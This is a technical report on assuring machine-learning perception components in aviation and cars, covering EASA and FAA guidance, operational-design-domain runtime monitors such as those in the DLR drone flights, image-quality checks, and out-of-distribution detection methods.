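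| EXP-05 | Enable the system to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in range and distribution | Alarm rates on both sides of each limit, and for strange objects in permitted conditions |
| EXP-06 | Enable it to monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Tests showing that the check responds to real errors in the runway's position |
| EXP-07 | Enable it to monitor whether confidence in the output is high enough | The measured share of correct answers at each level of confidence |
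| EXP-19 | Inform the user of unsafe operating conditions in time to act | Simulator trials that measure how quickly pilots respond correctly |
| SRM-01 | Decide whether gaps in the assurance call for extra protection | A list of partly met objectives and the risk each one leaves |
| SRM-02 | Provide that protection | Tests of the switch to a backup, and an analysis of faults that could disable both |

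DA-02 lists ODD monitoring and OOD detection separately. A developer needs both checks because an image of a cow on the runway in clear daylight could meet every ODD limit on height, distance and visibility and still be OOD.

The word "distribution" in EXP-05 may refer to a single image, which could be OOD, or to the mix of images over many flights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses the runway in 1% of daytime images and 6% of dusk images. If 5% of the test images show dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%. An operator that flies 60% of its approaches at dusk would have a rate of 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%. The claimed error rate would no longer hold, even though every image is familiar and within its permitted range.

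No check on a single image can find this problem. Elsewhere, EASA gives input drift from the original ODD assumptions as an example of what recorded flight data should reveal. The safest reading of EXP-05 is therefore that it requires both an onboard check of each image and statistics across flights. The applicant should also agree with EASA on which boundaries are meant, because the Concept Paper's main text refers to "ODD boundaries" and its summary table to "operational boundaries".

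EXP-06 is harder to meet. The correct output is not available for comparison, so a developer has to choose a substitute measure of error, such as the difference between the detected runway position and its position on a map, and show how closely that measure follows the true error. A check that raises an alarm only for wildly implausible positions might miss an error of 20 metres.

EXP-07 requires the system to compute a level of confidence in its output. A good measure is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Developers can verify this on test images from the ODD, but the calibration may not hold on unfamiliar images, as Cheng and colleagues' clothing experiment showed for uncorrected scores. A system that meets EXP-07 therefore still needs to meet EXP-05.

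Meeting EXP-19 depends on timing as much as on detection. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second on a three-degree path covers 700 metres and loses about 37 metres of height in ten seconds. An alarm that a pilot needs ten seconds to understand may come too late near the ground. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) warned aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A related objective, EXP-18, is to provide training and instructions on handling monitor alarms, and EXP-08 is to include the monitoring results in the recorded data.

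SRM-01 and SRM-02 deal with the risk that remains when developers cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. They don't compensate for a missing safety assessment. To decide whether extra protection is necessary, the applicant considers how completely it has met those objectives, any in-service experience, the component's criticality and how much authority the system has. For protection, EASA suggests monitoring the component's output, shutting the component off when necessary and recovering with a conventional backup. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes a similar arrangement.

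An input monitor could also trigger the backup, since EASA says only that its suggested means "may" be used. But a developer should be careful about counting the same monitor both towards EXP-05 and as extra protection, because a monitor that only partly meets EXP-05 is weak evidence of protection against the gap it leaves. EASA also says the protection may have to be independent of the ML component, which would be hard to show for a second network that uses the same camera and training images.

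### What force the European texts have

EASA writes every objective with "should" and says the Concept Paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. It also concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some objectives. How far an objective applies depends on the system's assurance level and AI level, and at some assurance levels EASA leaves some objectives to the applicant's discretion.

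EASA may nevertheless bring the paper into an individual certification project, for example through a Certification Review Item, a document that records an issue to resolve before approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this with the first applications from several manufacturers. The paper's objectives can then become part of how those applicants gain approval.

Researchers sometimes leave out these distinctions. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) lists "mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions during operation" under certification guidance. This fairly describes where EASA is heading, but "mandatory" is too strong because EASA describes its paper as non-definitive.

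NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025, may lead to binding rules. EASA describes it as a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second notice would link this general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA planned to issue the second notice in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In September 2026, EASA's list of recent publications included the first notice but not the second.

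EASA told Halldale that the proposal addresses how systems behave on data from outside their intended domain. Organizations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations, keep records and monitor systems in service. Certified systems could not continue learning during operation. These duties emphasize tracking performance over time more than EXP-05 does, and it is unclear from EASA's description whether each input needs an onboard check.

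EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026. The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3) among the additions, and mentions no change to the input-monitoring objectives. At Level 3 there may be no person present to receive the warning that EXP-19 requires. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, describes a possible replacement for that person called "delegated oversight", in which an independent system oversees the automation. According to the summary, safety risk mitigation now concerns the dangers of automation with little or no direct human oversight. If the final text keeps that change, SRM-01 and SRM-02 will have a different purpose than in Issue 02.

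| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Guidance, which EASA can bring into a certification project |
| NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025 | Proposal |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026, absent from EASA's September list | None |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Comment period ended 12 August 2026 | Draft guidance |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | None yet, voluntary once published |

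### The draft industry standard and assurance level C

ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's status page, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

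The 2025 draft covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and only if they stop learning before they enter service. It also covers assurance levels no higher than C. Aviation engineers assign levels from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have, and higher levels require more evidence. Level A, the highest, is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level E is for those with no effect on safety. Level C is for "major" failures, which significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, and may injure people.

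A runway detector that advises a pilot with a clear view of the runway might be at level C. If the same detector were the only source of guidance for a drone carrying passengers, an error could cause a crash, and the detector would be at level A or B. The draft standard would not cover it, and EASA says it will initially accept no ML component containing items at those levels.

The limits may also affect the monitor. EASA initially restricts unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, to level D. An autoencoder like SMIRK's needs no labels, so it would probably fall under this restriction. The developer of a level C detector could struggle to get such a monitor approved at level C, and might prefer conventional checks or a monitor that learns from labelled examples. EASA doesn't discuss this case, so an applicant should raise it early.

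The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 does not cover human factors, so a company that follows it will need separate evidence that pilots understand an alarm and respond in time. Once the standard is published, its use will be voluntary, but the FAA and EASA could each recognize it as a way to meet their rules, as they did with DO-178C.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA had not published a list of objectives like EASA's when Bezzecchi and colleagues compared the two agencies in 2025. It asks applicants to use the existing certification process and settles new questions in an issue paper for each project. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with low-criticality functions and gaining early experience in lower-risk settings, including drones. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change once in service, from "learning" AI, which does, and limits the first approvals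 to learned AI.

The main precedent is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins classified the function at level D and submitted a description of the network, its ODD, the training data and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that explains how this evidence can satisfy the rules.

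This shows that a neural network can pass through the existing process, but it is weak guidance for a camera-based detector. The network imitates an existing algorithm, so engineers have a reference for the correct answer. Perception has no such reference. If the network's inputs are a few quantities such as weight and temperature, checking their ranges is also much easier than judging whether an image resembles the training data.

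The FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for the finished model: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. Input monitoring is not on the list, but the FAA defines unintended behaviour as the model's output for inputs outside its ODD. An applicant who has to control that behaviour must either keep such inputs from reaching the model or detect them when they do, so the FAA's approach can also lead to a monitor.

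The agency also has doubts about ARP6983, because the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the model they deploy. If the FAA and EASA require different evidence, a manufacturer may have to justify the same monitor twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue for a common process to avoid this. Their employers would benefit from one, and Collins was the applicant in the precedent, but duplicate certification does add cost.

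### How the aviation and automotive routes differ

European aviation guidance names input monitoring as an objective, whereas car makers largely have to derive the requirement from a hazard analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 narrows this difference because its clause on measures during operation requires car makers to consider what happens after deployment. But whether a project needs an input monitor still appears to depend on its safety argument.

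The two starting points can produce different monitors. SMIRK's hazard analysis led to a monitor that works only after a detection and only beyond ten metres. Those limits would be hard to reconcile with EXP-05, which concerns the component's inputs whether or not the component has detected anything.

The aviation route has the opposite weakness, because a monitor could meet EXP-05 and still miss errors on familiar images, like those that Guérin and colleagues found. EXP-05 also sets no limit on misses or false alarms. Like a car maker, the applicant has to calculate those limits from the safety assessment, by working out how often the detector may mislead the pilot or autopilot and how often its guidance may be unavailable.

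## Checking operating conditions and image quality

The simplest input monitor compares measurements such as altitude and speed with the limits in the ODD. It needs no machine learning, so engineers can read and test each rule separately. It is harder to choose limits that are relevant to the detector's performance and to find a measurement for each.

### From an operating condition to a rule

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts ODD parameters into environmental (such as rain and scene brightness), operational (such as altitude and pitch) and system health (such as whether a sensor has failed). Developers can easily forget system health. If they tested a detector only with a clean, working camera, they have no evidence that it works with a scratched lens.

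*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes a table that lists each parameter's permitted values, its expected distribution and the sensor that supplies it. If the sensor cell is empty, the aircraft cannot check that parameter directly. Any parameter missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the component, and developers have to verify that assumption.

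The table below applies this idea to a drone that DLR researchers used to test a person detector.

| Parameter | Permitted values | Effect on the detector | Source at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude above ground | 20 to 50 m | People look too small from higher up and too large from lower down | Satellite position and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image | Flight controller |
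| Camera angle | −10° to +10° | A tilted camera shows people from another side | The drone's attitude, since the camera is fixed |
| Location | Inside four overlapping zones | The background stays plain and familiar | Satellite position |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | Darkness and haze hide people | None |

Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, automated the step from such a list to a working monitor. Their software exports the limits as a text file, and a script translates each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of sensor data. A trigger is a condition that raises an alarm when it becomes true. With simplified names, the altitude rules look like this:

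```
input height: Float64
trigger height < 200.0 "Too low"
trigger height > 230.0 "Too high"
```

The flight controller logs altitude above sea level, so heights of 20 and 50 metres above ground that is itself at 180 metres become altitudes of 200 and 230 metres. The log also uses millimetres where the ODD uses metres, and engineers have to match each ODD parameter with the right column of the log by hand.

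Errors in these conversions are easy to make and can be dangerous. Comparing a value in millimetres with a limit of 230 would set off the alarm throughout the flight, and testers would notice immediately. But an error that makes the value too small can go unnoticed. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling error that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is outside the permitted range, into 2,000 feet, so the monitor accepts the input. They suggest comparing the value with an independent measurement.

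A fixed offset of 180 metres also works only over flat ground. Torens and colleagues suggest treating the first altitude in the log as zero, but this fails if recording starts in the air, as it did in their simulated flights. The monitor in the DLR flight tests instead looks up the terrain height at the drone's current position and subtracts it from the drone's altitude.

A rule can also combine parameters. For the approach path of two to four degrees described earlier, an aircraft is too high when its height exceeds 0.07 times its distance from the runway, and too low when its height is less than 0.035 times that distance. Two triggers can express these limits. If height and distance readings arrive at different rates, engineers also have to decide how old a reading can be before the comparison becomes meaningless.

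Each limit can have a warning limit just inside it, so that the operator learns the drone is approaching the edge of the ODD before it gets there. The drone's warning limits are 25 and 45 metres. Torens and colleagues ran the generated rules on logs from real drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737 that they deliberately steered out of its limits. A compiler can turn RTLola rules into C++ or Rust code that runs on board.

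### Conditions that no sensor measures

"Light rain" and "urban area" are natural entries in an ODD, but no instrument measures either directly. Torens and colleagues discuss a language for defining such concepts by measurements. Light rain, for example, could be defined as droplets below a certain size and a rain rate below a certain value. This helps only if the aircraft can measure both. Otherwise, it might use data from a weather service, which may reflect conditions at the nearest weather station better than those in front of the camera. Engineers can also write "cobblestone" into a car's ODD, but a sensor may not be able to tell cobblestones from concrete.

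The DLR drone had no trigger for the condition of daylight and good weather, and the crew met it by choosing when to fly. This is reasonable for a test campaign, but in a commercial service someone would have to be responsible for checking the weather before and during each flight, or the system would have to infer it from the image.

Sensors can also fail. Torens and colleagues conclude that without the necessary sensor data, nobody can establish whether the aircraft is inside the ODD, so using the ML component is not safe. A trigger such as `height > 230.0` does not fire when no heights arrive, so the monitor needs a further rule that raises an alarm when a reading is missing or too old.

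### The DLR air-taxi flights

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* tests how much such simple limits can improve a detector's results. In the scenario, an air taxi approaches a landing pad and must not land if anyone is standing on it. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins stood in for the people. The detector was YOLOv7-tiny, a small version of a widely used object-detection network, which the team trained on a public set of aerial images and recordings from its own earlier flights. The detector ran on board the drone and processed up to 15 images per second.

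One monitor checked altitude, speed, camera angle and location, and another checked the image. A software switch treated the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the input. In October 2022 the team flew the same route twelve times, at 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down except where the table lists other values.

| Flight | Setting | Within the limits on altitude, speed and angle? |
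|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, with one stretch at 30 m | Yes, but on the lower limit |
| 4 | 20 m at 15 m/s | No |
| 5 | 80 m | No |
| 6 | 10 m | No |
| 9, 10 | 40 m, camera tilted 45° forward or backward | No |
| 11 | 15 m at 15 m/s | No |
| 12 | 40 m, adhesive tape over the lens | Yes |

The camera recorded 6,993 images, and the team picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 people in them by hand. Across all the labelled images, the detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51. After the team removed images from outside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

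This is strong evidence that the detector works much better inside its ODD, but it overstates how much the monitor would help on an ordinary flight. Half of the flights left the ODD on purpose, and at least about 40% of the labelled people must have been in images from outside it for the overall recall to be as low as 0.51. If only 2% of people on ordinary flights appeared in such images, and the detector missed all of them, its recall without a monitor would be 0.98 × 0.87, or 0.85. Removing those images would raise it only to 0.87.

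The detector also missed 13% of the people inside the ODD, and a check on altitude or speed cannot find those errors. The DLR team notes that an aircraft can hover over the pad for a few seconds and examine it many times. This helps if the errors vary from image to image, but a person who blends into the background may be missed in all of them.

The results also don't show that the limits are in the right place. The team chose them from the available training data and its own judgment. The test flights jumped well past them, from 40 to 80 metres and from 5 to 15 m/s, so a limit of 60 metres might have worked just as well as 50. To find out, the team would need labelled images from several altitudes on both sides of the limit. Flight 3 was at exactly 20 metres, where an altitude error of one metre can change whether the monitor accepts the image.

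The monitor displayed its results to an operator on the ground and was not connected to the autopilot. The flights therefore tested whether filtering improves the detector's scores, but not whether the aircraft would respond safely to an alarm. The detector and the monitors also shared one computer, and the team postponed adding the independent hardware that certification may require.

### Four measures of image quality

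The DLR team's second monitor computes four numbers from each image. The team chose these numbers after interviewing experts on machine perception. In the formulas below, N is the number of pixels. For pixel j, gⱼ is the grey value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), sⱼ is the colour saturation, also from 0 to 255, and eⱼ is the output of a Laplace filter, which responds strongly where a pixel differs from its neighbours. The share of pixels with grey value i is pᵢ.

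| Measure | Formula | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Σ gⱼ / (255 N) | Underexposure if low, overexposure if high |
| Saturation | Σ sⱼ / (255 N) | Haze if low |
| Entropy | −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / 8 | Low contrast if low |
| Edges | (number of pixels with eⱼ ≥ 25) / N | Blur if low |

All four measures range from 0 to 1. Entropy describes how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 possible grey values. It is calculated in bits and divided by eight, the maximum. An image in a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0. If half the pixels are black and half are white, the image has one bit of entropy, which gives 1/8. If every grey value is equally common, it has eight bits, which gives 1.

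For flight 12, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred or damaged camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy had much the same distributions as on the other flights. Only the edge measure separated the taped images, where it was at most 0.01, from the clear ones, where it was at least 0.1. Any threshold between those values would have sorted every image correctly.

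The difference comes from the formulas. Brightness, saturation and entropy don't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling a photograph's pixels would leave them unchanged. Blur mostly mixes neighbouring pixels, which has little effect on averages but removes the sharp differences that the Laplace filter detects. The taped flight was also within the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, so a monitor without image checks would have accepted it.

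The gap between 0.01 and 0.1 is wide, but it comes from one heavy blur over one airfield. The edge measure depends on the scene as well as the lens, so a sharp photograph of smooth, empty concrete could have far fewer edges than a slightly blurred photograph of a gravel path. The experiment compared image measures rather than detection scores, so it does not show how much blur the detector can tolerate. To set a limit, an engineer would have to blur labelled images by increasing amounts and record where recall starts to fall.

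The DLR team considered two kinds of limit for these measures. A fixed limit rejects extreme images, such as nearly black ones, regardless of how the detector was trained. A limit based on the training data is set by computing the measure for every training image, fitting a curve to the results and rejecting values that were rare in training. Checking each measure separately and rejecting an image if any value is unusual increases false alarms. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of good images, together they can reject up to 4%. The team therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the four values are in combination.

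### Glare, fog and dust in Tesla's cars

Detecting degraded images also matters outside test flights. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, for example, steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and the investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua (新华社).

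By July 2026 the case had grown to about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that cites the American site Electrek. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' performance, and NHTSA found that the software had failed to detect such conditions.

The investigation was then in the engineering-analysis stage, the last before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one for everything related to an internal document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". Tesla began removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and has relied on cameras since. NHTSA believes the document may reflect Tesla's knowledge of the weaknesses of a camera-only system, but it has not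 made a finding. Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. As of 22 July 2026, the case was still open.

NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change in which Tesla switched the warning for a degraded system from red to yellow and removed its sound. Detecting a blinded camera doesn't protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice the warning, so detection and warning need separate tests.

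Glare is hard to detect with measures like DLR's because they average over the whole image. If low sun turns 5% of the pixels from a medium grey of 100 to pure white, brightness rises by 0.05 × 155/255, or about 0.03. A passing cloud could cause the same change, but the white pixels may be where a pedestrian is standing. Computing the measures separately for small regions of the image would make the change obvious, but it would also require setting more limits and create more chances of a false alarm. Fog is easier to detect with whole-image measures because it usually affects much of the image and lowers saturation, contrast and edges together.

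### Finding the limits in recorded data

Engineers can also derive the limits from recorded data, which helps when parameters depend on each other in ways that experts cannot easily write down. The obvious method is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the recorded points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Its weakness is that it also encloses any empty regions between the points.

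Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead give every recorded condition a small zone of influence. A new condition x gets a score αᵢ(x) from each recorded condition i. The score is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The method combines the scores as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

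If two recorded conditions give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give 0, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The new condition counts as inside the ODD if its total reaches a threshold. Because the total falls gradually, a monitor could warn before the aircraft crosses the boundary.

The team tested the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems, which use neural networks to advise a pilot to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft approaches. The inputs are a few numbers, such as relative altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest. In one test, the researchers excluded a region of the vertical system's data. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from that region, while the new method accepted 4.2%. Its rate fell to 0.55% when the researchers supplied examples of points that should be outside.

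The method was much worse at recognizing the whole ODD. With a threshold chosen to exclude about 10% of valid recorded conditions, it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the vertical system's known ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. Over 99% of the points it accepted were inside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues attribute the low acceptance rates to large parts of the ODD that the recorded flights never visited. A monitor built this way would reject many permitted conditions, though arguably it should, since nobody has data for them.

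Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, that the recordings show where a system has operated but not where it is safe. If a drone had often flown in fog and failed to detect people there, the ODD would still include fog. Developers therefore need to combine recorded conditions with test results, as the DLR team did when it compared scores inside and outside its limits. The method also takes measured parameters as input, so it can check altitude and speed but cannot by itself check the content of an image.

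### Checking that the data cover the ODD

A range check relies on the developers having tested the whole range. If the ODD permits 20 to 50 metres but the test images stop at 40, the monitor will accept an image from 48 metres even though there is no evidence that the detector works there. EASA therefore asks for test data that cover the whole ODD, with enough examples of each condition in realistic proportions.

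Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, count which combinations of operating conditions the data cover. They divide each parameter into intervals, list all combinations of intervals, remove those that are impossible or harmless, and check whether the data contain at least one example of each remaining combination. The output includes a list of the missing combinations, which developers can use to plan further tests.

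Their example is VerticalCAS, another version of the vertical collision-avoidance system. Its five inputs produce 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9, or about 55 million, combinations. Treating the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as fixed leaves 192,000. The researchers then use physics to remove situations that cannot lead to a collision. If the other aircraft flies level and one's own can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, a near-collision in t seconds is possible only from a height difference of at most

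100 + (3,200 / 60) × t feet,

where 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near-collision. With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so the method can drop combinations with a larger difference. It also drops cases in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer.

The existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, so the figure can't be used to judge the system. Successive rows are nearly identical, as with SMIRK's simulated images, so a large number of rows does not imply high coverage.

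The reduction depends on its assumptions. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend, as real ones do, the fixed vertical speed is no longer justified and many combinations return. A camera's ODD would be even harder to cover, since it may include light, weather, runway surface and vibration, and the method doesn't yet handle categories with no natural order, such as surface type. The researchers stress that even complete coverage, with one example per combination, proves only that somebody tested each combination, not that the network gave the right answer.

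The other half of EASA's request concerns proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the intended distribution of each parameter, P, with the distribution in the data, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)).

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In the earlier runway detector example, 5% of the test images were taken at dusk, but the operator flew 60% of its approaches at dusk. With natural logarithms, D is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14. The researchers propose treating a D of 0.5 or more as a failure, though this is their own guideline and EASA sets no number.

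The relative altitudes in the vertical system's data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled about 90% of its 100 intervals, but D was 1.04 because most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet on either side. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The target was an assumption based on expert knowledge, so a failure could mean that the data are unbalanced or that the experts guessed wrong. The researchers found the standard chi-squared test useless here because, with so many samples, it rejected even data that matched the target almost perfectly.

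These methods can check only the parameters that developers have listed. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off component whose ODD has just two parameters, altitude and Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound). Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The component can then receive values that are within both limits but mean something different than they did in the training data. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect such inputs, because developers who knew that temperature mattered would have made it a parameter.

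## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Checks on altitude, speed and brightness miss a strange object that appears in permitted conditions, because these measurements don't describe what the image shows. To detect the object, a monitor needs a model of what the training images have in common. Engineers fit such a detector to the training data before deployment. At runtime, it computes a score for how unfamiliar each new input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The inputs it catches depend largely on what the score measures.

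### Reconstructing the image

For an autoencoder like SMIRK's, the score is the average squared difference between the N values of the image x and those of its reconstruction x̂:

A(x) = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² / N.

The detector uses only the image. It relies on the assumption that the network will reconstruct familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, although the network is not trained to tell the two apart.

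In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) tested this assumption on a simulated braking system that estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. They trained the distance network and an autoencoder on the same 8,160 images, which showed little or no rain. In heavier rain, the autoencoder failed to reproduce details such as the rain on the ground, so its error rose. The distance network also became less accurate. In one run, its estimate was wrong by almost nine metres, and the car hit the stopped car.

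The reconstruction error also rises for objects that are hard to reconstruct but not unusual. In one run without unusual rain, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, and the score rose until the car had passed the sign.

Small strange objects cause the opposite problem, because averaging over the whole image can hide them. In an invented example, the background has an average squared error of 0.002 and a strange object has one of 0.1. If the object fills 1% of the image, the score is 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.003, which is below SMIRK's limit of 0.004. If the monitor scores only the area around the object, and the object fills half of that area, the score is about 0.05. This helps explain why SMIRK's monitor worked better on the area around a detected box than on the whole image.

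Cai and Koutsoukos also weighted each pixel's error by the pixel's influence on the distance estimate, so a badly drawn sign has little effect on the detector if the sign barely affected the estimate. The weights come from a saliency map, which shows which parts of an image most affect a network's output. The weighted detector was less sensitive to the sign, but on average it raised its alarms a few images later.

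Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network directly to detect unfamiliar images. The network φ turns each training image into a short list of numbers, and training moves these lists towards a fixed centre c. The score of a new image x is the squared distance between its list and the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². In the rain experiment, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped less with SVDD than with the autoencoder.

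### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

A perception network computes intermediate values from an image before it produces its output. The values in one of its later layers are called features, and images with similar content tend to have similar features. A detector can therefore measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the features vary together. Before deployment, engineers compute the mean μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair is linked. At runtime, the squared distance of a new feature list f is

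M² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula then becomes M² = (f₁² + f₂² − 1.6 f₁f₂) / 0.36.

| New image | Features | Straight-line distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 1.58 |
| B | (1.5, −1.5) | 2.12 | 4.74 |

Both images are the same straight-line distance from the mean, and neither has an unusual value for either feature. Image B is unusual because one feature is high while the other is low, which rarely happened in training. With a threshold of 3, the detector would reject B and accept A.

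The formula fits one oval cloud to all the data, so it can give a low distance to an image unlike any in the training set. Suppose half the training images show daylight and have features near (−3, 0), and the other half show dusk and have features near (3, 0). The mean is (0, 0), where there are no training images. A new image at (0, 0) would get a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, and would therefore be rated as more familiar than an ordinary dusk image, which would get about 1.

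A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this error by adding up the distances from the new image to its k closest neighbours among the training features. With k = 1, the image at (0, 0) scores about 3 and the ordinary dusk image scores close to 0. However, the detector has to store the training features and search them for every image. It also counts inputs as familiar when they resemble a mislabelled or corrupted training image.

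Density models offer a compromise. A Gaussian mixture model describes the training features by several oval clouds rather than one:

p(f) = π₁ N(f; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(f; μ_K, Σ_K).

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and covariance, and the weights π add up to one. The detector raises an alarm when log p(f) is low. A normalizing flow fits more complicated shapes. It is a reversible neural network g, trained to transform the training features into a single standard bell shape. The density of a new feature list f is N(g(f); 0, I) × |det J|, where J is the matrix of g's derivatives and its determinant corrects for the stretching and squeezing done by g.

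### Features from foundation models

A perception network's own features may be a poor basis for recognizing strange objects, because training leads it to keep only the information its task requires. Vision foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of images, often paired with text, so that they can be reused for many tasks. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used four of these models to extract features from ordinary driving images, then fitted density models to those features.

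Their best combination was a normalizing flow with features from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in text. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images this combination accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Share wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Real photographs of hazards lying on the road | 16% |
| Street scenes with objects added by an image generator | 2% |
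| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% |

The difference between the results for artificial and real rain suggests that artificial test images can mislead. Keser and colleagues attribute it to the artificial images showing drops on the lens, whereas the real ones show rain only in the surroundings. The result for generated objects may also be too favourable, since an image generator can leave traces that a detector might pick up.

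No foundation model was best in all conditions. When used with a normalizing flow, one version of CLIP (a model trained on pairs of images and captions) wrongly accepted 22% of the real rain images but 67% of those with light fog. A developer therefore has to choose the model for the conditions that matter most, and should test it on different images from those used to choose it.

Broad training seems to help most with strange objects. Keser and colleagues compared CLIP with a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs. A Gaussian mixture model failed to flag 36% of the road-hazard images when it used CLIP features and 62% when it used ImageNet features. In dense fog, it missed 47% with CLIP features and 28% with ImageNet features.

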